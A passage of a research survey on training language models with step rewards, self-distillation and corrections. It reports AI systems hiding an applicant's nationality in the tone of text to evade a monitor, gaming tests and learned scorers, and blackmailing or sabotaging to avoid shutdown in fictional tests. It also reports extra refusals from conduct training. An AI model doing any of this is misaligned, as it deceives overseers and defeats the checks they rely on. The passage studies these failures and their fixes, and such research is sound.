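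The other two experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. In the first experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge model rewarded tests for being valid and correct but not for covering the problem. If the problem is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, ten tests that all use isosceles triangles are correct, and a program that always answers "yes" will pass them. Ordinary training led to tests of this kind, and to programs that earned high rewards but did badly on hidden tests. Training with MONA produced better programs despite lower measured rewards.

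In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern, and scored higher than was possible without using nationality. With MONA, it scored close to that limit.

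In both language model tests, the two training methods used the same rewards, including those for the first step. The method that prevented hacking did so by stopping the second step's reward from influencing the first step, since step rewards alone weren't enough. The tests show how such hacks can arise but not how common they are, because the researchers designed the tasks to reward hacking.

The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hidden messages, since the model behaved much the same when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty. But penalising signs of bad intent in a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide them.

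### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

An overseer has to see why a move is good to approve it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a move that top players first took for a blunder. MONA would be unlikely to discover such a move. MONA can still improve on imitation, because if the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do from each position, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. Ordinary training on results can go further, and the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

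MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output. It could also mislead the overseer about how useful a step is. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough to judge reliably, which gets harder as agents become more capable.

Approval must also not depend on results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model make the decision from the rewritten application, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The model being trained again hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the rewrite, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. The Monte Carlo labels described earlier have the same weakness, because they judge a step by how often its continuations succeed. They therefore supply step rewards without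 the independent judgement that Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument requires.

### Testing learned scorers under pressure

Most step rewards come from learned scorers. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of tests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer that Zhang and colleagues had trained on filtered labels, and on two sizes of a scorer called Skywork.

They first edited solutions or questions and measured how the scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change for the 7-billion-parameter scorers.

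| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both scorers ignored rewording, as they should. But neither lowered its score much when the solution answered a different question. (The paper's text says that Skywork reliably caught swapped questions, which is hard to reconcile with an average drop of 0.20.)

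In the second test, an optimiser searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Adding these tokens to eight solutions to new problems raised the smaller Skywork scorer's average from 0.31 to 0.92. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". The same attack raised the larger Skywork scorer's average only from 0.32 to 0.38, and slightly lowered Qwen's.

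In the third test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, with the scores as its only reward. With the smaller Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen, which had resisted the token attack, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to stop after announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. Qwen looks for the first error, and an attempt that makes no claims has no errors to find. A scorer's resistance to a fixed attack therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well it will work as a training reward.

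Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork scorer was rewarding by having the trained model's solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% didn't necessarily come from better reasoning, since nearly all the answers were still wrong. The contest was far too hard for such a small model, which left little good reasoning to reward. The scores might have followed accuracy more closely on easier problems.

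### Appending problems, adding steps and removing them

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a more capable scorer that explains its judgement of each step before giving a verdict on the whole solution. They used a larger model's judgements as training labels and did not use any known answers. When they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter solver with the verdict, it learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The scorer judged the appended problem and gave full marks. Within 100 updates the reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on test problems fell to almost zero. A scorer that judged only the final answer failed in the same way after about 400 updates.

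Format rules stopped this exploit by requiring each solution to give exactly one answer, with nothing after it. With these rules, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 47.4% after training on the learned scorer's verdict and 43.9% after training on known answers. The gap was about the same, 45.2% to 41.4%, when the researchers averaged 16 attempts per problem. A learned scorer can therefore be a better reward than a correct answer key, at least for a while. The verdict gave every word in a solution the same advantage, so this gain didn't come from telling the solver where its errors were.

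Rewarding the steps directly created new ways to cheat. One formula was

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × verdict.

The handshake near miss has two correct steps out of three, so it earns 0.27 from the first term. If the learner divides the correct part into nine trivial steps, this rises to 0.36, though the answer is still 12. The solver learned to split steps in the same way, and later in training it took 39 steps to solve a problem that it had previously solved in 19. When another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the solver put its whole solution into one step.

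A third formula applied the verdict's advantage only to steps whose mark agreed with the verdict, so it didn't penalise correct steps in failed solutions. The solver learned to exploit this formula too, by adding steps. With a penalty for adding steps, the formula gave the best results, averaging 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone.

### When exploitation comes later

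Gadetsky and colleagues built a scorer without labels, and two mathematics solvers trained on it stably but exploited its counterpart trained on human labels. After training on the label-free scores alone, the solvers averaged 54.3% and 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 52.6% and 43.2% after training on known answers.

A third solver, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, exploited both scorers. With the scorer trained on human labels, it began to give empty or nearly empty answers after about 30 updates. With the other scorer, this took about 100 updates, and what it wrote still made sense. For example, when asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it correctly stated the two cases to solve but didn't solve them. Both scorers had rewarded answers for having no errors, as Qwen's scorer had in the contest experiment.

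Adding a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems did not reliably prevent this hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues investigated why their scorer is robust but do not think they have fully explained it. Training also stopped after 532 updates, so hacking might have appeared later in the runs that showed none.

### Letting the answer check decide first

A program that compares an answer with a known one is hard to exploit, but it doesn't check the method used to reach the answer. A learned scorer can detect a faulty method, though a policy can learn to get high scores by exploiting the scorer's errors.

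Outcome rewards lose their advantage when the model can influence the check, as it did by writing its own tests in the MONA experiment. Rahman and colleagues found another case when they rewarded the model for matching the most common of its own 16 answers instead of the known answer. This worked for about 150 updates, until the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Whether a model can influence or mislead the check therefore seems to matter more for safety than whether the reward is for steps or results.

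*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) combines the two kinds of reward by giving the answer check priority. If some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, training uses ordinary GRPO. Training uses step scores only when every attempt fails, because GRPO then provides no training signal. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the attempt. Training compares this sum with the average over all the steps in the group.

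The table shows the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | 24.8% |
| Product of the step scores | 10.0% |
| Product of the step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% |
| Separate credit for each step, only when all attempts fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

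Restricting when the step scores apply helped more than refining how they assign credit. The paper reports an average improvement of about 20% over using final answers alone, but that figure is a mean of relative gains. The absolute gain is 3.0 points, two of which come from a single test set. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the absolute gain is 1.6 points.

VeriGate also seems to reduce reward hacking. The researchers compared it with training on the product of the step scores, then graded both models' solutions with a second scorer that neither run had used as a reward. The model trained on the product averaged 0.51 on the scorer used in training but only 0.03 on the second. The VeriGate model averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models got fewer than 2% of the answers right in this comparison, so the evidence that VeriGate improves reasoning comes only from the second scorer, which may miss some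 kinds of errors.

The method is vulnerable when a model fails every attempt at a problem, because no correct answer is then available to contradict the step scores. At the start of training, the model failed every attempt on 46% of the problems in one dataset and 83% in a harder one. Raising all the scores for a problem by the same amount doesn't help the model, since training only compares them with one another, but the model could still gain by adding steps. If every step scores 0.9, the first step has a total of 2.7 in a failed attempt with three steps and 5.4 in one with six.

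InT also combines a fallible judge with an answer check, keeping only interventions that led to a right answer at least once. The solver learns from a fixed collection of these interventions, so it cannot discover what the judge accepts. This should make hacking less likely at that stage, although InT's experiments did not test for it. An unsound intervention can still pass the answer check if the solver reaches the right answer despite it.

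## Whether the gains carry over to new problems

Even without reward hacking, a model can improve a great deal on its training problems but hardly at all on others. Hübotter and colleagues could not have detected this in their coding evaluation of SDPO because they tested on the training problems. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment, but trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. They trained each of three models four times with each method, for 200 updates each time. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

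| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, training problems with extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

What SDPO learned was specific to the training problems, but it had not simply memorised their tests, since its programs also passed tests that training never used. Stopping earlier would not have helped. After 80 updates, about the length of the original runs, SDPO beat GRPO on the training problems with all three models but trailed it on new problems by 2.5 to 7.5 points.

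Most of GRPO's improvement didn't carry over to new problems either. With GRPO, Qwen3-8B gained about 21 points on the extra tests for the training problems, but only 3.7 on new problems. Outcome rewards still did better on the clean split.

### Losses in other fields

Adhinarta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on one field at a time and tested it in all five. Four of the fields were science subjects with four-option questions, and the fifth was tool use, where the model has to write the correct call to a program.

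| Trained on | Accuracy in that field before | After SDPO | After GRPO | Average change in the other four, SDPO | Average change in the other four, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5% | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3% | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 59.0% | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2% | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9% | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 | −2.1 |

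Some of the losses were severe. After SDPO training on biology, accuracy in materials science fell from 59.0% to 32.6%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. SDPO lowered accuracy on tool use itself, so although tool use looks like an exception, it had no gain to carry over.

GRPO mostly preserved what the model could already do. It added 13 to 28 points in the science subject used for training but only about one point elsewhere, which is weak evidence that outcome rewards teach generally useful reasoning.

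### Comparing the directions of the updates

Each training update moves a model's weights in some direction g. If J is the average reward on new problems and η is a small step size, the update changes J by about

η × (∇J · g),

where ∇J is the direction that raises J fastest. The update therefore helps with new problems only if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, which means that its cosine is positive. Adhinarta and colleagues estimated ∇J with GRPO on held-out problems and compared it with each method's update on the training problems. In programming, the cosines for the three models were +0.12, +0.07 and +0.42 for GRPO, and −0.17, +0.01 and +0.06 for SDPO.

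SDPO's updates were almost the same from run to run, whereas GRPO's varied a lot. So self-distillation provides the steady signal its supporters promise, but that signal is only weakly related to success on new problems.

The case for self-distillation assumes that the teacher is close to an ideal one, which gives each attempt a probability proportional to

π(attempt) × exp(reward ÷ β),

where β is a constant. This ideal teacher makes every correct attempt more likely by the same factor. Suppose a model counts the four people's handshakes correctly as 4 × 3 ÷ 2 in 10% of its attempts and as 3 + 2 + 1 in 2%. The ideal teacher raises both and keeps them at five to one. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that moving towards such a teacher has the same direction as following the reward. A real teacher that has just read "3 + 2 + 1" will favour that method and may reverse the ratio.

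The comparison somewhat favors GRPO, because GRPO also supplied the standard the methods were measured against. The comparison also covers only the first small step. In mathematics, OPSD (the self-distillation method whose teacher reads a reference solution) had negative cosines with all four Qwen3 models, yet in some settings it considerably raised their accuracy on new contest problems.

### Relying on a solution that won't be there

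One proposed cause of poor transfer is that the teacher's predictions depend on information the student will never have. A teacher that has read the solution may give "6" a high probability before the steps in the attempt justify it. The student can match that prediction on a training problem by associating the question with its answer, which doesn't help with new problems.

In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of self-distillation in mathematics, Robert and Qader (2026) point out that robotics researchers had met this problem before. A driving program that sees the exact layout of a street can teach one that has only a camera, because the camera picture shows where things are. But if the teacher acts on information the student cannot infer from its own observations, imitation leads to poor behaviour.

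The reference solution contributed little to OPSD's gains. Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly, and OPSD had paired a teacher that reasons at length with a student that answers directly. Adhinarta and colleagues varied the teacher's mode and its reference solution separately. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics contests when answering directly, which was 19.3% before training.

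| What the teacher read | Teacher reasons at length | Teacher answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's own solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |

The student was picking up the habit of reasoning at length, and the right solution helped no more than a wrong one. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the same pattern with three sizes of Qwen3. After 100 updates, students whose teacher was not given the solution scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points higher than those whose teacher was, although the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance.

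Qiu and Agarwal also tested how seeing a solution affects the teacher. On problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in 12 attempts, it then succeeded in 64% of attempts with the solution and 1% without. When it continued from a student's error, the solution raised its success rate from 66% to 88.5%. But when asked whether a student's work was correct so far, teachers of all three sizes flagged at most about a quarter of the faulty passages, even with the solution in view. A solution helps a model reach the answer without helping it notice where somebody else went wrong, which is a reason to expect more from feedback that identifies the error.

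Solutions can sometimes help. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues gave a teacher complete reasoning traces. After 50 updates, a 3-billion-parameter student from another model family had gained 2 points more than it did with a teacher that lacked the traces. By 100 updates, the students in both groups had fallen below their starting accuracy.

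The most direct evidence that the leaked answer does harm comes from removing it. Purified OPSD uses an extra teacher that reads the solution but not the problem. Its predictions cannot come from understanding the problem, so training discounts them. In Qiu and Agarwal's experiments, where students reasoned at length throughout, accuracy after 100 updates was 0.7 to 1.9 points above the starting level with Purified OPSD and 1.9 to 3.6 points below it with standard OPSD.

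### Losing the words that express doubt

A teacher model that has the answer is unlikely to write "wait" or "maybe". Suppose the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.10 at some point in a solution and the teacher gives it 0.01. The word's advantage is then −2.3, so training discourages it. On new problems, such words often appear where a model finds a mistake and tries something else.

Robert and Qader cite several studies that support this explanation. In one, Kaur and colleagues found that self-distillation lowered the accuracy of models that reason at length by up to 17% in relative terms, but helped models trained to answer directly. In another, Kim and colleagues linked the loss of doubt to worse results outside the training field.

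But suppressing these words cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found that every kind of reference they tried made the words less likely, both on the direct answers that gave good training results and on the long reasoning that gave bad ones. When they relaxed the training pressure on those words, the student used them about as often as before.

The effect may also be specific to solutions. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) found that a teacher given a critique favoured next words such as "Wait", "But" and "However" two to three times as often after errors as elsewhere. There was no such increase when the teacher was given a reference solution. A critique can therefore encourage reconsideration where it is needed, at least in the teacher's predictions.

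### Losing variety

Success on a new problem may require a method that was rare on the old ones. SDPO gives its teacher a successful attempt by the same model, and that attempt will usually use the model's most common method. If nine in ten correct solutions to the handshake problem use 4 × 3 ÷ 2, the teacher will mostly be given that method, and 3 + 2 + 1 will gradually disappear from the model's attempts. Robert and Qader report measurements by Nicolicioiu and colleagues that fit this account. Self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered its rate of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. In programming, Adhinarta and colleagues likewise found that SDPO produced fewer distinct solutions per training problem than GRPO.

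Self-distillation also directs much of its training at reasoning that was already correct. In *Beyond Imitation*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) located the first error in failed attempts at science questions and measured, word by word, how much SDPO's teacher and student disagreed. In all three subjects they examined, the disagreement was larger in the correct steps than in the sentence containing the error. Training therefore pushed the student to change valid reasoning that merely differed from the example, as Kara and Ersoy had found with reference solutions.

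These causes overlap, because a teacher that follows one known solution will express less doubt and accept fewer alternatives. No experiment has yet measured how much each contributes to the losses in other fields.

### Why outcome rewards forget less

Adhinarta and colleagues cite *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that reinforcement learning (RL) generalises better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning tasks. They suggest that this is because reinforcement learning changes the model less.

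*RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, suggests, in Robert and Qader's summary, that the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. Many policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts tends to find one close to the original. Fine-tuning on text the model didn't write can pull it much further away.

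Chu and colleagues' title is too simple to fit every result. In Adhinarta and colleagues' mathematics experiments, supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on new contest problems from 19.3% to 50.0% when the model answered directly, while GRPO raised it only to 23.7%. Supervised fine-tuning had probably taught the model to reason at length without being asked, which helps with any contest problem. It made no difference when the model was already reasoning at length.

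SDPO also learns from the model's own attempts, so learning this way does not by itself protect a model from forgetting. Robert and Qader suggest that self-distillation falls between the other two methods because a target for every word constrains a model more than one reward at the end does. They acknowledge that Hübotter and colleagues found the opposite, that SDPO lost less of the model's earlier ability than GRPO did. Nobody has explained the conflict. Adhinarta and colleagues' table is based on four repeated runs, so their result is unlikely to be due to chance, but they ran the test across fields on only one model.

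### Two attempts at a repair

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, reasoned that a large disagreement between teacher and student is a sign that the solution is doing the talking. Their method trains the student towards a mixture in which each word's probability is proportional to

teacher's probability^(1 − α) × student's probability^α.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained with DemoPSD on science subjects averaged 54.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 46.5% for SDPO. In chemistry, SDPO's accuracy peaked at 40.5% and then fell to 28.6%, while DemoPSD's ended at 41.8%, so much of the advantage there came from avoiding a decline. The comparison doesn't include GRPO. It also seems to have tested each model on the subject it was trained on, which measures transfer to harder problems more than to new fields.

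Li and colleagues also present DemoPSD's less predictable word choices as evidence that it preserves exploration. Robert and Qader warn against that inference, because Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that their self-distilled model chose words less predictably than one trained with GRPO but produced fewer kinds of solution.

In *MASS*, Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow (2026) gave the teacher several versions of the reference solution, each with random parts hidden, and averaged its predictions over them so that no single line could dominate. They trained on mathematics and tested on GPQA and on BBH, a varied collection of reasoning tasks.

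| Training on mathematics | Qwen3-8B, GPQA | Qwen3-8B, BBH | Olmo-3-7B, GPQA | Olmo-3-7B, BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 84.4% | 46.2% | 86.6% |
| OPSD | 54.8% | 82.9% | 43.9% | 85.0% |
| MASS | 58.3% | 84.6% | 46.9% | 86.8% |

MASS prevented the losses that OPSD caused, but its gains over the untrained model were less than one point, compared with about 7 points on mathematics contests. Like GRPO in the test across five fields, it mostly preserved existing ability. Liu and colleagues did not include GRPO in this comparison either.

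### Corrections confined to the first error

The failures above occurred when the feedback was a whole solution, a successful attempt at the same problem, or an error message. They don't show what happens when the feedback corrects only the faulty step and leaves the sound ones unchanged. Kara and Ersoy's critiques and InT's single-step interventions both did better than whole solutions, but only on mathematics. OpenAI ran tests on new exams in other subjects, but it used step labels to train a model to score solutions rather than write them.

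Zhao and colleagues' test of their own method, ROSD, comes closest to the missing test. In ROSD, the model compares each failed attempt with a successful one, writes a short account of what went wrong and how to fix it, and quotes the sentence with the first error. The teacher reads only the short account, and training starts at the quoted sentence, so the model isn't trained on the correct steps before it. Zhao and colleagues trained models on the same five fields that Adhinarta and colleagues used, with separate test questions, and report that ROSD did better than both SDPO and GRPO in each field. Because these comparisons test each model in the field it trained on, they don't show whether the benefit carries over to other fields.

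Knowing only where a mistake is may bring some benefit. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model find the first mistake in each failed attempt, and GRPO then penalised only the words from that point on. They report a 7% improvement over ordinary GRPO across 12 settings in mathematics and programming. The student never reads a correction, so this is a step label. It had also trained in both fields.

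*Learning from Failures* (2026) trained a model to correct failed attempts in mathematics and found that it also became better at correcting and criticising answers in other kinds of reasoning. However, a model can get better at correcting answers without making fewer mistakes on its first attempt. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) found that corrections collected on small mazes also helped on larger ones, but it put the corrections in the prompt rather than training the model on them.

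A small experiment by Qiu and Agarwal produced the least encouraging result. GPT-5.6-Sol marked an error in each failed attempt and wrote an instruction for repairing it. The teacher used this instruction and the reference solution to continue from the error to the right answer, and the student trained on these continuations. The student learned to predict corrections it had not seen, but it recovered from errors less often than a student trained with standard OPSD. When corrections replaced all the usual training, average accuracy on five mathematics contests fell 7.3 points below the starting level for a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one.

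The recovery test had only 20 to 25 questions per model, and the models already got about 90% of them right before training, so there was little room to improve. The drop in contest scores is stronger evidence, but the training differed from InT's in two ways that might explain it. The corrections continued to the final answer, whereas the InT experiments had found that fine-tuning on the rest of a successful solution did much worse than stopping after the repaired step. The student also had no outcome-reward training afterwards, which InT relies on to make the model a better solver once it has learned the corrections.

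## Whether corrections teach judgement about conduct

Questions about how a model should act usually have no answer key. Suppose an assistant with access to a company's email finds signs that a manager is overcharging a client. It could ask the manager, tell a director, warn the client or do nothing, and reasonable people would disagree about which is best. InT confirmed that a correction worked by checking whether the repaired solution reached the right answer, but no program can do that here. Trainers can ask a person or another model to judge the response instead. It also matters more that lessons about conduct carry over to new situations, because developers can't train on every situation in which a model might do harm.

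### Revising harmful answers

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built an early collection of corrected conduct. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In their example, someone asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then worked on its own answer:

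1. It criticised the answer in light of a written principle, here by pointing out that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
2. It rewrote the answer to remove the harm.
3. It repeated both steps with randomly chosen principles until it had written four revisions.

Bai and colleagues used 16 principles and 182,831 prompts to produce about 730,000 revisions. They used these revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers, to fine-tune a model that had learned only to predict text.

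That model's training data included neither the original answers nor the critiques, so it couldn't compare a mistake with its repair. The wifi answer also wasn't a near miss, because no part of it was worth keeping, and the revision replaced all of it with advice against hacking. The critiques contributed little, since large models wrote almost equally harmless revisions without them. The largest model's critiques were also often inaccurate or exaggerated.

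Fine-tuning on the revisions made the model less harmful than the purely helpful model, but more harmful than one trained on people's judgements of harm. Bai and colleagues improved it further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on another model's comparisons of whole answers. After too much of this training, the model responded to most hostile prompts by telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Crowdworkers judged all these models in conversations similar to the training data, so the results provide little evidence about transfer.

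### Reasoning from written rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches models the text of safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before answering. OpenAI used it on its o-series of reasoning models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the steps. A reasoning model is given the relevant rules with each prompt and answers it, and a reward model filters the results. The trainer then removes the rules and fine-tunes a model on the remaining reasoning and answers. Reinforcement learning often follows.

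This resembles self-distillation with rules in place of feedback, because the model learns to answer as if it could still see the rules. But the model learns from complete answers, not from corrections of its own attempts.

Pathmanathan and Huang trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on reasoning written by other models. The trained models learned to write out reasoning about safety but still gave unsafe answers to some requests. When the researchers sampled eight answers per request, many requests that had first produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. Training had also changed the model's word probabilities less in the unsafe answers. A model can therefore learn to write the reasoning while what it learned earlier still determines some of its answers. These models were fairly small, so the problem may be less severe in the ones OpenAI trained.

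### Training a model not to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used this failure to compare kinds of training. They tested models in three scenarios, each offering an unethical way to reach a goal: blackmail, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. In one version of the blackmail test, a model learns from company emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair.

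The researchers blame gaps in the safety training of the Claude 4 models. That training consisted almost entirely of chat, but in the tests a model could act through software tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a similar result, in which training on human feedback improved a misaligned model's conduct in chat but not when it acted as an agent.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them. In the main comparison, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on three kinds of conversation:

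- **Good behaviour in dilemmas like the tests.** Claude wrote the responses, and the researchers kept those in which it didn't take the unethical option.
- **Good behaviour with ethical reasoning, in dilemmas like the tests.** Claude wrote these under extra instructions, for instance to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. The researchers removed the instructions before training.
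- **Advice to people facing dilemmas.** A person has to decide what to do, and Claude only discusses the decision.

In one of the advice conversations, a security engineer at a power grid wants automated defences to do more without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a threshold, asks why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the software more authority.

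The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the three scenarios.

| Training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
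| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, and the model trained on advice did best. They warn that training close to a test makes the test less able to detect a problem that remains elsewhere.

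Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. This is weaker evidence than the audit because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Separating reasons from variety

The drop from 15% to 3% is good evidence that reasons matter. Both sets contained similar dilemmas, and Claude behaved well in all the responses. Limiting each set to 8,000 conversations gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. But the extra instructions asked for honesty, openness and respect for human decisions as well as careful thought, so the responses may have helped partly by showing those attitudes more clearly.

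After Claude drafted the advice, a fresh copy of Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. The copy then rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better. When the researchers left out this last rewrite, misbehaviour after training was 19% instead of 1%.

This is the closest the study comes to correcting near misses. The first drafts were already attempts to follow the constitution, and rewriting improved them. But the model trained only on the finished responses, without the drafts that would have shown what changed. The comparison also doesn't show whether better reasons, better advice or something else in the rewritten text made the difference.

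Comparing the advice with the test-like dilemmas can't show whether reasons or variety made the advice carry over further. The 85-million-token set of dilemmas also contained ethical reasoning, yet the model trained on it did worse in the wider audit, so reasons alone can't explain the difference. The advice conversations also covered different situations, left the decision to someone else and were rewritten more.

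Variety can help even without added reasons. In a reinforcement learning experiment, Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' harmful requests the same but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. The model's behaviour in the three scenarios improved somewhat faster than with the plain requests.

The test-like dilemmas were situations that resembled an earlier failure, not attempts that were almost right, so these results don't count against training on near misses. Training only on dilemmas like these may teach a model too little, for the same reason that Joshi and He's edited sentences did. If every example contains an obvious chance to sabotage a rival, a model can learn to avoid sabotage without learning why it is wrong. The large effect of the final rewrite suggests that correcting almost-good responses is worthwhile if the situations are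 varied.

Some of the training that carried over involved no corrections. The researchers trained models on articles and other documents about the constitution, and on fictional stories in which AI characters behaved well and the narrator explained their thinking. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers aren't sure which features of the stories matter, and suspect that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

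### Rewarding good conduct with a score

OpenAI researchers got broad improvements without giving the model corrections or explanations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in 12 fields to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. Each conversation came with written criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning, and the rest was standard training. A comparison model received the same amount of training on standard data alone.

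The model rewarded for these traits did better on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers hadn't built for this dataset, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When the special conversations were only about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

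Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the varied conversations alone could produce the gains. They used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. Scores did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the original reward improved scores on seven. The standard used to judge the responses therefore mattered more than the range of situations.

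This experiment separates the effect of the reward from that of the data, but it doesn't compare reasons with demonstrations. It shows that scoring a whole response can broadly improve conduct. Such a score contains more information than a check of a mathematical answer, because the criteria can cover how a model reaches and presents its advice.

Part of the improvement came from caution. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the conduct tests, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

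Training aimed at a known failure can also improve behaviour on tests it was not optimised for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten failures, including deception and flattery, with each agent working on one failure at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for and in audits with several turns of conversation. This result differs from what Kutasov and colleagues found with test-like dilemmas, possibly because each agent had to improve results on several benchmarks at once, so a fix that suited only one would have scored poorly.

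The evidence favours explaining good conduct over merely showing it. It leaves open whether correcting an almost-good response works better than writing a good one from scratch, because none of these experiments compares explanations, demonstrations and corrections of a model's own mistakes in the same situations.

### How far the training reaches

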